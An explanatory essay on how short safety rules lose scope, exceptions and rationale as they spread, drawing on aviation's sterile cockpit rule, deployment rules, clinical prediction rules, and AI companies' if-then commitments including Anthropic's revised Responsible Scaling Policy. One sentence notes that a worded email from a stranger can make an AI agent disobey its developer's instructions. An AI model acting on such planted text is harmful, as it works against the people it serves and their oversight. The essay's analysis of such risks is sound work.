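# How simplified safety rules and slogans spread to practitioners and drift from their original meaning

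## What a simplified safety rule is and who uses it

A simplified safety rule is a short instruction that tells people what to do in a particular situation, drawn from longer reasoning about a hazard. Experts write such rules for people who must deal with the hazard at work and have no time to study it, such as nurses, pilots, factory workers and software engineers. A well-known example is aviation's "sterile cockpit" rule. Airline pilots may do only what the safe operation of the aircraft requires while taxiing, taking off or landing, and at any other time below 10,000 feet except in cruise. They may not eat, chat about politics or radio ahead about passengers' connections.

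"Safety first" is a slogan, a short phrase that expresses a safety aim without specifying what to do in a particular situation. The sterile cockpit rule prohibits a captain at 6,000 feet from pointing out a landmark to the passengers, whereas a captain with only the slogan would have to judge whether doing so was safe. U.S. Steel used the phrase before the National Safety Council, a business-led body founded in 1912, made it popular. According to the Department of Labor's *Progressive Era Investigations*, the company also set up a central committee in 1908 with the power to make safety rules for its plants and inspect them, and it spent about $750,000 a year on improvements. If the mills became safer, the rules, inspections and equipment are more likely reasons than the slogan.

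People can also hold each other to a rule in a way they cannot with a slogan like "safety first", because no inspector could name the moment an airline stopped putting safety first. An action-linked commitment has the form "if X happens, I do Y", and others can see when it is broken. A captain makes one when she tells her crew "below 10,000 feet we talk only about the flight", and an inspector in the spare cockpit seat can tell whether she keeps it.

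### Rationale and scope

A rule's rationale explains what harm the rule prevents and how. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave the rationale for the sterile cockpit rule in *Elimination of Duties and Activities of Flight Crewmembers* (1981), the notice that introduced the rule. Takeoffs, landings and instrument approaches pack many complex tasks into a short time, and a pilot who is busy with something else then may leave out an essential step, such as lowering the landing gear. The agency had reviewed 475 examples of cockpit distraction from a national incident-reporting system, covering July 1976 to March 1980, and it cited two crashes in which cockpit discipline had broken down.

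Several commenters thought the new rule unnecessary because regulations already forbade careless or reckless flying. The FAA replied that none of those regulations specifically banned unrelated tasks during the busy parts of a flight. That seems right, since a ban on "careless" flying gives a captain little more guidance than "safety first" about whether to radio the caterers.

A rule's scope is the set of situations it was meant to cover. In August 1980, the FAA first proposed that its sterile cockpit rule cover every part of a flight except cruise. Commenters objected that some short flights barely have a cruise, so their crews would have to keep the cockpit sterile almost from gate to gate. Another argued that conversation helps pilots stay alert, and the agency saw considerable merit in that. It settled on applying the rule below 10,000 feet, with cruise exempt at any altitude. That limit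 is therefore a negotiated stand-in for workload, and nothing in particular happens to a pilot's attention at 10,000 feet.

The current regulation, given in full in the eCFR's *Flight crewmember duties*, has four paragraphs, a definition of taxi and a string of examples. Few people remember all of it. Business Aviation Insider (2024), a trade magazine, reduced the rule to one sentence that bans non-essential activity in any operation below 10,000 feet, leaving out the exception for cruise. This is compression, the shortening of a rule by dropping scope, exceptions or rationale. Compression can make a rule easier to remember, but the magazine's version is over-inclusive, meaning that it forbids harmless cases: two pilots cruising at 8,000 feet would have to give up all small talk.

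A rule is under-inclusive when it misses harmful cases, and the full regulation has such a gap. In *The Sterile Cockpit*, Sumwalt (1993) passed on a pilot's point that a boundary measured from sea level may be too low at high airports. After takeoff from a runway at 6,000 feet, the sterile period ends after only 4,000 feet of climb, when the crew may still be busy. Fidelity is how much of a message's original content survives when someone passes it on. The magazine's sentence has fairly high fidelity because it kept the ban and the altitude and lost one exception.

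### Drift, revision, adaptation and violation

A rule drifts when what it says, means or leads people to do changes without a decision by anyone responsible for it. The sterile cockpit rule, which bans nonessential communication between cabin and cockpit, drifted among flight attendants. In 1981 the FAA explained that an attendant could still report a serious illness, though not a broken coffee maker. In *Cockpit/Cabin Communication*, Chute and Wiener (1996) gathered incident reports in which attendants understood the rule to be much stricter. On one flight, severe turbulence near Orlando injured both attendants and several passengers. The pilots heard about the injuries only after they had parked, because the attendants thought the cockpit was sterile. In another report, a pilot described attendants who believed they must not "bother" the cockpit even when the cabin was unsafe for landing.

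People's understanding of the regulation had changed while its text stayed the same, which is an example of meaning drift. Incident reports cannot show how common the misreading was, and Chute and Wiener also give other reasons for silence, including self-doubt and fear of a rebuke from the captain. The FAA's *Communication and Coordination Between Flightcrew Members and Flight Attendants* (2020) still warns airlines that a "misconception" of the rule could make attendants hesitate to report smoke or a medical emergency.

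In practical drift, the rule stays on paper while everyday practice moves away from it, which can happen even when pilots understand the rule. Sumwalt reviewed 63 incident reports that analysts had already linked to the sterile cockpit rule. Nearly half involved a departure from the correct altitude, and the most frequent violation was idle conversation between the pilots. He thought most crews had not meant to disobey: "It just happens." *Sterile Cockpit*, a Code7700 web page by a pilot for other pilots, says the rule is easy to ignore among colleagues who are comfortable flying together.

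Neither source measures how far ordinary practice had moved, since Sumwalt's reports all came from flights where something had gone wrong. A survey by Chute and Wiener gives a hint about attitudes. They asked 171 pilots and 129 flight attendants at two US airlines what should happen if an attendant finds, three minutes before departure, that the caterers have loaded no milk. Of the pilots, 24% wanted to be told at once, even with the cockpit sterile, although the regulation lists ordering galley supplies among the duties it forbids. Only about 4% of the attendants would have told them.

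A revision is an announced change to a rule by those responsible for it. The Federal Register (2014), the US government's official journal, describes a revision of the sterile cockpit rule. The 1981 rule did not cover cruise, and two pilots absorbed in their laptops during cruise had flown 150 miles past their destination. Congress legislated in 2012, the FAA published a proposal and received 63 comments, and from April 2014 airline pilots could not use phones or laptops for personal purposes at their stations in any phase of flight. Some pilots objected that books and crosswords had kept them awake on long flights for decades and that tablets now served the same purpose. The agency agreed that mental engagement helps, but cited research suggesting that vivid displays can absorb too much of a pilot's attention. Anyone can look up who made this change, when and why, but nobody can do that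 for the attendants' belief that they must never call.

Sensible local adaptation changes the details of a rule to suit local conditions but keeps its rationale. In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *AMC1 ORO.GEN.110(f) Operator responsibilities*, measures the 10,000 feet from the airport instead of from sea level, which avoids the problem with high runways. It also lets the captain extend the sterile period to other phases of flight. The operator that Code7700 describes has added climbs and descents within 1,000 feet of levelling off, another time when pilots easily miss an altitude. The FAA had allowed for such additions in 1981 by letting operators add examples of nonessential duties to their manuals as long as they met the minimum.

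A plain violation, in which someone breaks a rule that clearly applies to them and their situation, does not change the rule. On February 12, 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, and killed 50 people. AIN (2009), an aviation news outlet, reported from the public hearing that the crew had held non-essential conversation below 10,000 feet, including one three-minute discussion. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, identified the captain's wrong response to a stall warning as the probable cause and listed the breach of sterile cockpit procedures as a contributing factor. According to the FAA's *Colgan Findings* (2022), the conversation delayed the completion of a checklist.

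The line between violation and practical drift is not sharp. One crew's lapse is a violation, but when enough crews lapse often enough, it becomes normal practice. According to the Federal Register, investigators spoke after the Colgan Air crash of a continuing number of accidents involving a breakdown in sterile cockpit discipline, which suggests the problem was not limited to one crew.

### Practitioners, in aviation and in AI

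A practitioner is someone who must act safely in their work but is not an expert in the theory of the hazard. An airline captain is a practitioner under the sterile cockpit rule, because the hazard is divided attention and a captain can fly superbly without having read any of the psychology behind it. A flight attendant has even less of the relevant knowledge. She has to judge what is essential to the flight, often without being able to tell its altitude, because the cabin has no altimeter.

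Artificial intelligence has a similar division of labour. A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. With further training, it can answer questions and follow instructions. An AI agent is a language model that can also use tools and take actions, such as reading a mailbox, running code or issuing a refund. The companies that train these models employ researchers who study how they fail, but most of the people who put the models to use work elsewhere.

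A developer at a retailer, for example, can rent a model over the internet and connect it to the firm's order system with ordinary programming skills. She decides what the agent may read and what it may do without approval, so much of its safety depends on her. Her job doesn't require her to know how the model's makers trained it, or why a cleverly worded email from a stranger might make it disobey her instructions. She is a practitioner in the same sense as the flight attendant, and any safety guidance she has is probably short.

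### The argument for short rules

The case for giving such people simplified rules rests on four premises:

1. Most practitioners cannot learn the theory of the hazard.
2. A short rule gives most of the protection in the cases they meet.
3. They will apply it.
4. It will still mean the same after it has spread.

If all four are true, experts who want practitioners to act safely should write short rules and spread them widely. Checklists rely on much the same assumptions.

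Each premise can fail while the others hold. Suppose the retailer's developers receive the rule "a person approves every payment the agent makes". They may follow it exactly while the agent causes harm by mailing out customer records, which the rule doesn't cover, so it protects less than its writers thought. Or payments may be the real danger, but the person in charge of approvals may be clicking "yes" to everything by the second week. Or everyone may be diligent, but by the time the rule reaches a third company, "approves" may mean that somebody glances at a list at the end of the month.

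The result is different if the premise about learning the theory is false. If developers could find out in a few days how agents go wrong, the rule would protect them as well as before. The only change would be that the experts no longer had an excuse for leaving out the reasons.

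## What a short rule leaves out

A full safety rule has five parts, and the rationale is only one of them. Many software teams have the rule "don't deploy on Fridays", where deploying a change means putting it into live use. Written out for a small online shop, the full rule might read like this:

*If it is Friday and you are about to deploy a change, wait until Monday. This applies to the systems our customers use, for as long as nobody here works weekends. Deploy security fixes and repairs to an outage at once. Faults can take hours to show up, and by Friday evening the people who could fix them have gone home.*

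The trigger is the event that calls for action. Here, a developer is about to deploy on a Friday. The action is to wait until Monday. The scope is customer-facing systems at a firm without weekend staff, and the exceptions are security fixes and repairs. The last sentence gives the rationale. The four-word version keeps only the trigger and the action.

The only parts a rule must have are a trigger and an action. A developer told to "wait before you deploy" can't tell whether to wait on a Tuesday, because the rule has no trigger. "Friday deployments are risky" lacks an action, so like a slogan it leaves each developer to judge what to do.

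It is harder to notice that a short rule has lost its scope, because the rule still sounds complete. A developer told not to release on Fridays might hold back a change to an internal test system that no customer will ever see. If the company later hires weekend staff who can fix a bad release, its developers might still avoid Friday releases even though the reason for the rule is gone.

A lost exception can do more harm. Suppose the shop learns on Friday morning that thieves can read card numbers through its payment page, and a fix is ready by noon. A developer who knows only the four-word rule will wait until Monday to release it, leaving card numbers exposed all weekend.

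The rationale matters most in cases that the rule's author didn't foresee. "Don't deploy on Fridays" exists because fewer people are available over the weekend to fix a failed deployment. A developer who doesn't know this may follow the rule and still deploy at five o'clock on the Thursday before a long holiday weekend, or just after midnight on a Saturday.

Most Fridays involve no holiday, no stolen card numbers and no test system, and on those days the short rule leads to the same decision as the full one. This is why a short rule might give most of the protection. Whether it does depends on how many cases are unusual and how much harm they cause.

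### Deciding in advance or afterwards

Lawyers have long argued about how much of an instruction to settle beforehand. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of law, Kaplow (1992) defines a rule as one whose content lawmakers set before people act, and a standard as one that gets its content only afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because it settles nearly everything before anyone drives, while a duty to drive safely is a standard because a police officer or a court decides later what was safe. The regulations against careless flying, which the FAA thought no substitute for the sterile cockpit rule, were standards in this sense.

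The choice depends largely on how much effort each option takes. Whoever writes the Friday rule has to work out once how long faults take to appear and when the staff leave. If the manager asks only for "responsible" deployments, every developer has to work it out alone, or guess what the manager will call irresponsible after something breaks. A rule saves more work the more often the same situation comes up. Writing one in advance may be wasted effort for a kind of deployment that the firm will make only once.

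In *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate question of how finely to distinguish different sorts of behaviour. Both versions of the Friday rule are rules because their content is fixed in advance, and they differ only in how finely they sort deployments. Compressing a rule usually makes it coarser. If it is compressed as far as "deploy responsibly", it is no longer a rule. It becomes a standard if somebody will later judge what was responsible, and otherwise a slogan.

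### Rules that forbid too much and too little

A coarse rule gets some cases wrong even when everyone obeys it. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer built a theory of rules on this fact in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) and summarised it in an article the same year, *Rules and the Rule of Law*. He describes a rule as a generalisation that serves a purpose but fits it imperfectly. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign is over-inclusive because it excludes a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because, read literally, it lets in a bear.

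Schauer points out that one of these mistakes is harder to correct on the spot than the other. Letting the guide dog in only narrows the rule, while turning the bear away extends it, which seems to claim more authority. Safety rules may have the same problem. A developer who sees a danger on a Wednesday, when the Friday rule doesn't apply, may feel she has no standing to delay a colleague's work.

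When following a rule would serve its purpose badly, people can treat it as a rule of thumb and set it aside, which is roughly how US regulators meant employers to treat the "four-fifths rule" for spotting discrimination in hiring. Or they can follow it anyway, treating it as what Schauer calls an entrenched rule. *The Deceptive Nature of Rules*, an article in legal theory, argues that a rule of thumb is only advice, and that a rule prevents errors only if it stops people from considering further how to act. If so, whoever issues a useful rule has to tell people that it is right in every case it covers, which is untrue of an over-inclusive rule.

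### What the errors cost

An invented example shows when a rule with many errors is still worth having. Suppose a company plans 1,000 deployments, of which 100 are hazardous. Developers who follow a short rule stop 90 of the hazardous deployments and 150 of the 900 harmless ones. Novices who rely on their own judgement stop 60 hazardous and 45 harmless deployments, and an expert stops 97 hazardous and 20 harmless ones. A miss, meaning a hazardous deployment that goes ahead, is 50 times as bad as a needless stop.

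| Who decides | Misses | Needless stops | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers following the rule | 10 | 150 | 10 × 50 + 150 = 650 |
| Novices using their judgement | 40 | 45 | 40 × 50 + 45 = 2,045 |
| An expert | 3 | 20 | 3 × 50 + 20 = 170 |

Developers who follow the rule stop more than three times as many harmless deployments as the novices do, but the total harm from their errors is less than a third as large. They avoid 30 of the novices' misses and add 105 needless stops, so the rule is better than the novices' approach only if a miss is more than 105 ÷ 30 = 3.5 times as bad as a needless stop. If a miss is more than 75 times as bad, the company would do better to stop all 1,000 deployments than to use the rule.

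The expert makes fewer misses and fewer needless stops than the rule, so the expert's errors cost less however much a miss costs. The difference is equivalent to the cost of 480 needless stops, or 0.48 of a needless stop per deployment. But the expert's time also costs money, and if a review costs more than that difference per deployment, the company should use the rule.

By the same arithmetic, two extra misses would cancel the benefit of an exception that lets 100 more harmless deployments through. Because a miss does so much more harm than a needless delay, the rule's author has good reason to keep exceptions few, even if the rule then looks stupid to the people it holds up.

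These figures assume that everybody follows the rule. Suppose some people ignore it and stop nothing at all, perhaps because they have lost the habit of looking for hazards themselves. If nobody followed the rule, the cost would be 100 × 50 = 5,000. If a share *a* of deployments followed it, the cost would be 650*a* + 5,000(1 − *a*), which is below the novices' 2,045 only if *a* is above about 68%. Adherence in some workplaces is lower than that, even for rules the staff agree with. If the people who ignore the rule use their judgement as well as the novices did, any amount of adherence helps.

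### Following a rule that is sometimes wrong

Of the 240 deployments that the rule stops in this example, 150 are harmless. A developer who knew nothing about a stopped deployment and assumed it was harmless would be right five times out of eight. Yet if she and her colleagues overrode the rule every time, they would save 150 and lose 90 × 50 = 4,500. Overriding is worthwhile only if she is more than 98% sure that the deployment is harmless.

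Schauer makes much the same case for following a rule that is sometimes wrong. People who depart from a rule to avoid its mistakes will make their own, and may make more than the rule would. He asks whether it is immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand to one that makes ten. He thinks it would be a statistical fallacy to abandon the better procedure because one of its six mistakes is in plain view.

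The argument looks weak when someone really knows that she is facing an exception. If the developer can see that her change only corrects a spelling mistake on a help page, following the rule gains nothing, and it seems irrational to get this case wrong because the rule works better on average across a thousand others. Some philosophers think people should decide each case on its merits and count the value of having a rule as one of them. Schauer reads Michael Moore, another philosopher of law, as holding a view like this.

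Schauer grants, for the sake of argument, that a person ought always to do what she thinks best, but replies that the designer of a system can still be right to prevent her. He calls this the asymmetry of authority. The designer has to choose before the cases arise, and knows only that some of the people who feel sure will be mistaken. In one of Schauer's examples, a police officer concludes that an unauthorised wiretap would help to convict a dangerous criminal without causing any of the harm that the ban on such wiretaps is meant to prevent. She may be correct, but Schauer is still reluctant to give police officers the power to revise the rule.

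That seems a good answer for the company, but it doesn't help the developer much, since the company still wants her to do something she believes is wrong. Schauer considers punishing every departure from a rule, including those that turn out well, but doubts that most societies could bring themselves to do it. His alternative is to punish only the mistaken departures, but severely, so that people break the rule only when they are nearly certain. In the invented example that policy is about right, since the developer needs to be 98% sure. In practice, though, severe punishment also gives people a reason to hide their mistakes.

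### Short rules against formulas and doctors

In the invented numbers, the rule performs much better than novices and not much worse than the expert. Medicine has real data on how well short rules perform, because doctors use them for diagnosis and later tests often show who was ill.

Green and Mehr (1997), in *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?*, studied a 100-bed rural hospital. Doctors in training there chose whether to send patients with suspected heart disease to the coronary care unit or to an ordinary bed with a heart monitor. In 1984 and 1985 they sent 97 of 108 patients (90%) to the unit, although only 24 of the 108 had had a heart attack. In November 1987, Green gave a talk to the department about a formula that turns seven yes-or-no findings into a probability of acute heart disease. Every other week for a year, starting in July 1988, the doctors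 had pocket cards with the formula's results.

The cards made no difference. The doctors sent 57% of patients to the unit in weeks with the cards and 53% in weeks without them. But the rate had already fallen to 56% in the six months before the cards arrived, and it was 64% in the six months after the trial. The doctors were sending fewer people to the unit unnecessarily and catching heart attacks as well as before. In interviews they remembered the findings that went into the probabilities, even months later, but not the probabilities themselves. Green and Mehr thought the talk had taught them what to look at.

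They then tested two simple strategies on the hospital's records. The first sends a patient to the unit if more than two of the seven findings are present. The second sends everyone with a certain change in the electrocardiogram, and everyone whose main complaint is chest pain and who has at least one other finding. Both strategies did as well as the formula.

This is encouraging for short rules, but the evidence is thin. There were 59 heart attacks across all four periods, the study had no comparison hospital, and Green and Mehr, who had set out to test the cards, could not exclude other explanations. In an editorial in the same issue, *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, Hagen (1997) doubted that a single talk had caused the change, since the audience was small and got informal feedback for months afterwards. The doctors were also not following either of the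 simple strategies as a rule, because Green and Mehr worked those out later.

Accounts of the study have since grown more favourable. In *Smart strategies for doctors and doctors-in-training* (2009), Wegwarth, Gaissmaier and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who study simple strategies that ignore most of the available information, present the electrocardiogram strategy as a "fast-and-frugal tree", a short series of yes-or-no questions in which the doctor can often stop after the first or second. They write that the tree was more accurate than the formula, but Green and Mehr had claimed only that it did as well. A later article, *The power of simplicity*, says the researchers implemented the tree in place of the formula, which the 1997 paper does not report.

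Wegwarth and colleagues are more convincing on why a short rule can predict as well as a longer formula. A formula with many terms closely fits the patients it came from, including chance features of that group that will not recur in the next one. Statisticians call this overfitting. A rule with three questions is less prone to it, so it has its best chance against a longer formula when data are scarce or when the new cases differ from the old ones. Wegwarth and colleagues accept that the heart formula may have beaten the tree among the several thousand New England patients on whom researchers had validated the formula, but they doubt that it would also do so in Seattle.

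Under a two-question decision tree for children with pneumonia, doctors prescribe macrolides, a type of antibiotic, only if the child is over three and has had a fever for more than two days. The tree identified 72% of the cases at high risk of the infection that macrolides are meant to treat, compared with 75% for a scoring table that doctors have to look up. The difference of three percentage points seems small given that doctors can remember the tree at the bedside.

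*Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) reports a similar result from a broader test. It used 22 datasets to compare standard statistical models, which could use every factor (38 on average), with rules that add up at most ten factors, each with a small whole-number weight. Each method's score was the chance that it would rank a random positive case above a random negative one. Rounding the weights to whole numbers between −3 and 3 lowered the score by less than one percentage point. The complex models kept some advantage, but a smaller one than the authors thought people would expect.

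Diagnostic formulas are rarely clearly better than experienced doctors. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) collected 31 studies that tested rules and doctors' judgement on the same patients, giving 46 comparisons. The rules came from statistical analysis of earlier patients, and not all of them were short. In 36 comparisons the rule and the doctors missed a similar share of cases, and in nine of those the rule also raised fewer false alarms. The rule missed more cases in eight comparisons. In the other two it missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Most of the studies had weaknesses, and one common weakness would have favoured the rules.

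The doctors may have had some help from the rules, which would make this result less poor for rules than it sounds. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors collected their data on a structured form, which could include the very findings the rule relied on. If Green and Mehr are right that most of a rule's benefit comes from knowing where to look, those doctors already had much of that benefit. The review also provides little evidence about novices, the main intended users of short rules, because only three of the studies covered junior staff alone.

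Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences between doctors' judgement and rules came from where each set the threshold for calling a patient ill. For example, their review gives figures for a 2008 study by Kline and colleagues of 8,138 emergency patients who might have had a blood clot in the lung. Doctors' judgement caught 71% of the clots, while a strict rule, which clears a patient only if none of its warning signs is present, caught 96%. But the doctors cleared 67% of all the patients and the rule only 24%. On those figures, the rule avoids about 140 misses but causes some 3,300 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a missed clot is worse than about 24 needless investigations.

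Rules can also help once doctors use them. *Decision Rule Improves Cardiac Triage* describes an emergency department before and after it adopted a rule for patients with suspected heart trouble. Under the rule, doctors kept 36% of the patients who went on to have no major complications out of the scarce heart beds, up from 21% before. Of the 35 patients who had major complications under the rule, 33 were in a heart bed, compared with eight of nine before. Nine patients are too few to establish that the rule was as safe as what it replaced.

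A complex model outperforms a short rule when data are plentiful and the future resembles the past, because it can learn real patterns that the rule has to ignore. Supporters of simple strategies accept this. *Heuristics as conceptual lens for understanding and studying the usage of bibliometrics* (2018) recommends complex methods for some environments and mentions a small decision tree that Katsikopoulos devised in 2011 for deciding when to use such trees.

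A short rule also works poorly when no small set of signs separates the dangerous cases from the rest. *Forecasting Postoperative Delirium in Older Adult Patients with Fast-and-Frugal Decision Trees* built a four-question tree from the records of 394 patients, 99 of whom became delirious after surgery. The tree flagged 84% of the patients who became delirious but also 54% of those who stayed well, which comes to about 16 misses and 159 false alarms. A hospital would do better to flag nobody if a miss is less than about twice as bad as a false alarm, and to flag everyone if a miss is more than about eight and a half times as bad.

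## Concrete instructions compared with abstract principles

The third premise in the argument for short rules is that practitioners will apply them. One reason to expect this is that a rule specifies when to act, whereas people using a principle must recognize for themselves when it applies.

### Plans of the form "if X, then I do Y"

Psychologists have studied this difference in the plans people make for themselves. A goal intention specifies what a person wants to do, such as finish a paper. An implementation intention adds when and how she will act, in the same "if X happens, I do Y" form as an action-linked commitment. In an example from the psychology article *Weakness of the will* (2014), a writer resolves to start the second section of her paper immediately after finishing the first. Her plan ties the action to an event she will notice, so she doesn't have to remember the goal at the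 right moment or decide again whether to pursue it.

A goal intention is much like a slogan that someone has adopted. A pilot who intends to avoid distractions still has to notice, in the middle of a conversation, that he has become distracted. The sterile cockpit rule bans nonessential conversation below a set altitude, so he can tell from the altimeter when to stop talking.

*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests of whether if-then plans help people achieve their goals. On average, people with a plan did 0.65 standard deviations better than people without one (d = 0.65). If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of the people without one.

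*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025), a later review of 642 tests, reports effect sizes between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. At the lower figure, the average planner does better than only about 61% of people without such a plan. Plans worked better when they had the if-then form, when people badly wanted the goal and when they rehearsed the plan. Two of the three authors also wrote the 2006 review, so this is not an independent check. The averages may also be too high, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, and collecting more tests doesn't by itself correct for that.

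A safety rule differs from these plans because somebody else writes it. According to *Weakness of the will*, it doesn't seem to matter whether people choose a goal or an experimenter assigns it, but the participants who were assigned a goal had adopted it. A developer who thinks her company's payment rule is pointless has adopted neither the goal nor the plan. An employer might therefore achieve more by asking developers to turn the rule into a plan of their own and practise it than by emailing it to them.

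### Eleven dilemmas, with and without a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and intends it as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether seeing the code changes what developers say they would do. The participants, 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the US with at least five years' experience, each imagined joining a company as its lead developer. About half were told that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others were told that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text.

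Everyone then answered 11 vignettes, each a short description of a dilemma with two possible actions and an "unsure" option. Some came from questions programmers had posted online about topics like collecting users' data or being honest with customers. In another, the participant could either copy data to a personal hard drive to work at home or stay late at the office.

The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any vignette, among either students or professionals. The result for students was the same after excluding the two who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the page about the company.

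A study of this size could easily miss a useful effect. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 27 percentage points, and testing 11 vignettes at once means the difference must be even larger. On the vignette about user data, 59% of the professionals with the code chose the second action, compared with 46% of those without it. Among students, the figures were 52% and 35%. One gap like this in 11 vignettes may well be due to chance. If it is real, the code changed about one in eight professionals' decisions on that vignette, a worthwhile effect for a few minutes' reading.

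The study also compared a set of principles only with a slogan, since the control group had heard that the company had strong ethical standards. No participant received a concrete instruction such as "if a feature needs users' locations, ask the privacy team first", so the result can't show that one would have worked better. Vignettes would be a poor test of such an instruction anyway, because they present the dilemma to participants, and much of the benefit of an if-then plan is that it helps people notice when the plan applies and act on it.

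McNamara and colleagues point out that they measured intentions, not behaviour. In one way that makes the result worse for the code, because the participants had just seen it and doing the right thing on a questionnaire is easy. A code that changes no answers under those conditions seems unlikely to change many decisions under a deadline. Still, they cite six earlier studies from other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, and only two that found no effect.

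One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only while regulators were testing them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 with the code of ethics said they would write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 without the code. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had said they would write it, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow such news may be more careful in general, but McNamara and colleagues suggest that comparing decisions with notorious cases could help developers. This is plausible because a developer who knows the Volkswagen story may recognise the situation when her manager asks for something similar, as she would recognise the "if" in a plan.

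### If-then commitments at AI companies

A company can make the same kind of plan in public. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) recommends that AI developers do this for models that don't exist yet. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer must delay it until specified protections are in place.

In his main example, the capability is advising a non-expert well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer of such a model may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting this advice. It must also store the model where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that can't do both should not release or keep the model.

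People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on this commitment, because those who expect it soon will also expect the protections soon, while those who doubt it will ever come can expect to pay for little more than some testing. Karnofsky discloses an interest in the matter, as he is married to the president of Anthropic, an AI company that had already adopted a policy of this kind.

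A dangerous capability is much harder to observe than an altitude. Nobody can responsibly run the direct test, which would be to give people without expertise the model and some laboratory equipment and see whether they could make a weapon. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. These tests are most informative while models still fail them, because a model that does badly probably can't give competent advice on making weapons, while one that does well may or may not be able to.

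### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It grouped protections into "AI Safety Levels" and required a higher level for more dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text as saying this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures.

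The pledge had an exception, which was in a footnote. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes how the exception grew. At first Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it said it might lower its protections if another developer was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

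Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. It dropped the general pledge but kept the protections already in force. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are as good. It does not promise to wait when a careless competitor is close behind.

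This was a revision rather than drift, because Anthropic announced the new version, explained it and recorded it in a changelog. According to the announcement (Anthropic, 2026), the company's models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were too weak to establish that the risk was high. More powerful models were available by the time longer laboratory studies finished. Governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped, and it thought the highest levels of protection might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

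Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), agrees that announcing the change was better than silently breaking the pledge later, but thinks people had relied on the pledge. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast". One of them, Evan Hubinger, had told a sceptic in writing that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Hubinger has since answered that he meant only that the policy made clear where the lines were, and that he never said the company would not move them.

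Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In the LessWrong discussion of his post, one critic objects that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

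The old exception doesn't fully excuse the new policy. As Mowshowitz quotes it, the exception applied when another developer was passing a threshold without protections, so that Anthropic would add only a little to the risk. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could be the first to pass a threshold in a close race. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to prefer it to keeping a pledge to pause that they doubted Anthropic would ever honour. They still worry that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken those policies.

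### What outsiders could see

Anthropic's history offers a rough test of whether concrete wording makes a departure easier to see. The company made a concrete pledge to pause, and people believed it had also made a vaguer promise not to push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Mowshowitz recalls hearing the vaguer promise in various wordings. When Anthropic's models reached the frontier, the response was that it had never promised this. Habryka says the evidence for that promise is mostly private, whereas for the pause pledge "we have great receipts". Journalists and researchers could compare the pledge's original sentence with the new policy and see what had been removed. They still disagreed about how binding the pledge had been, but both sides were arguing about the same text.

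In a smaller case, a concrete deadline made a breach identifiable. In an October 2024 review, still on its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted finishing a round of model tests three days after the three-month deadline. A principle like "test models regularly" sets no deadline, so a three-day delay would not have breached it. However, outsiders knew about the delay because the company reported it. Anthropic said the extra days had produced better tests, and it extended the interval to six months. That may have been a sensible correction, but the first visible breach of the deadline still led to a looser one.

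Nobody could point to a similar breach of the pause pledge. Anthropic withdrew it before any model had clearly met the conditions for a pause. Outsiders would have had trouble recognising such a model, because the company itself decided whether a threshold had been crossed and they had no measurement like an altimeter reading to check. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

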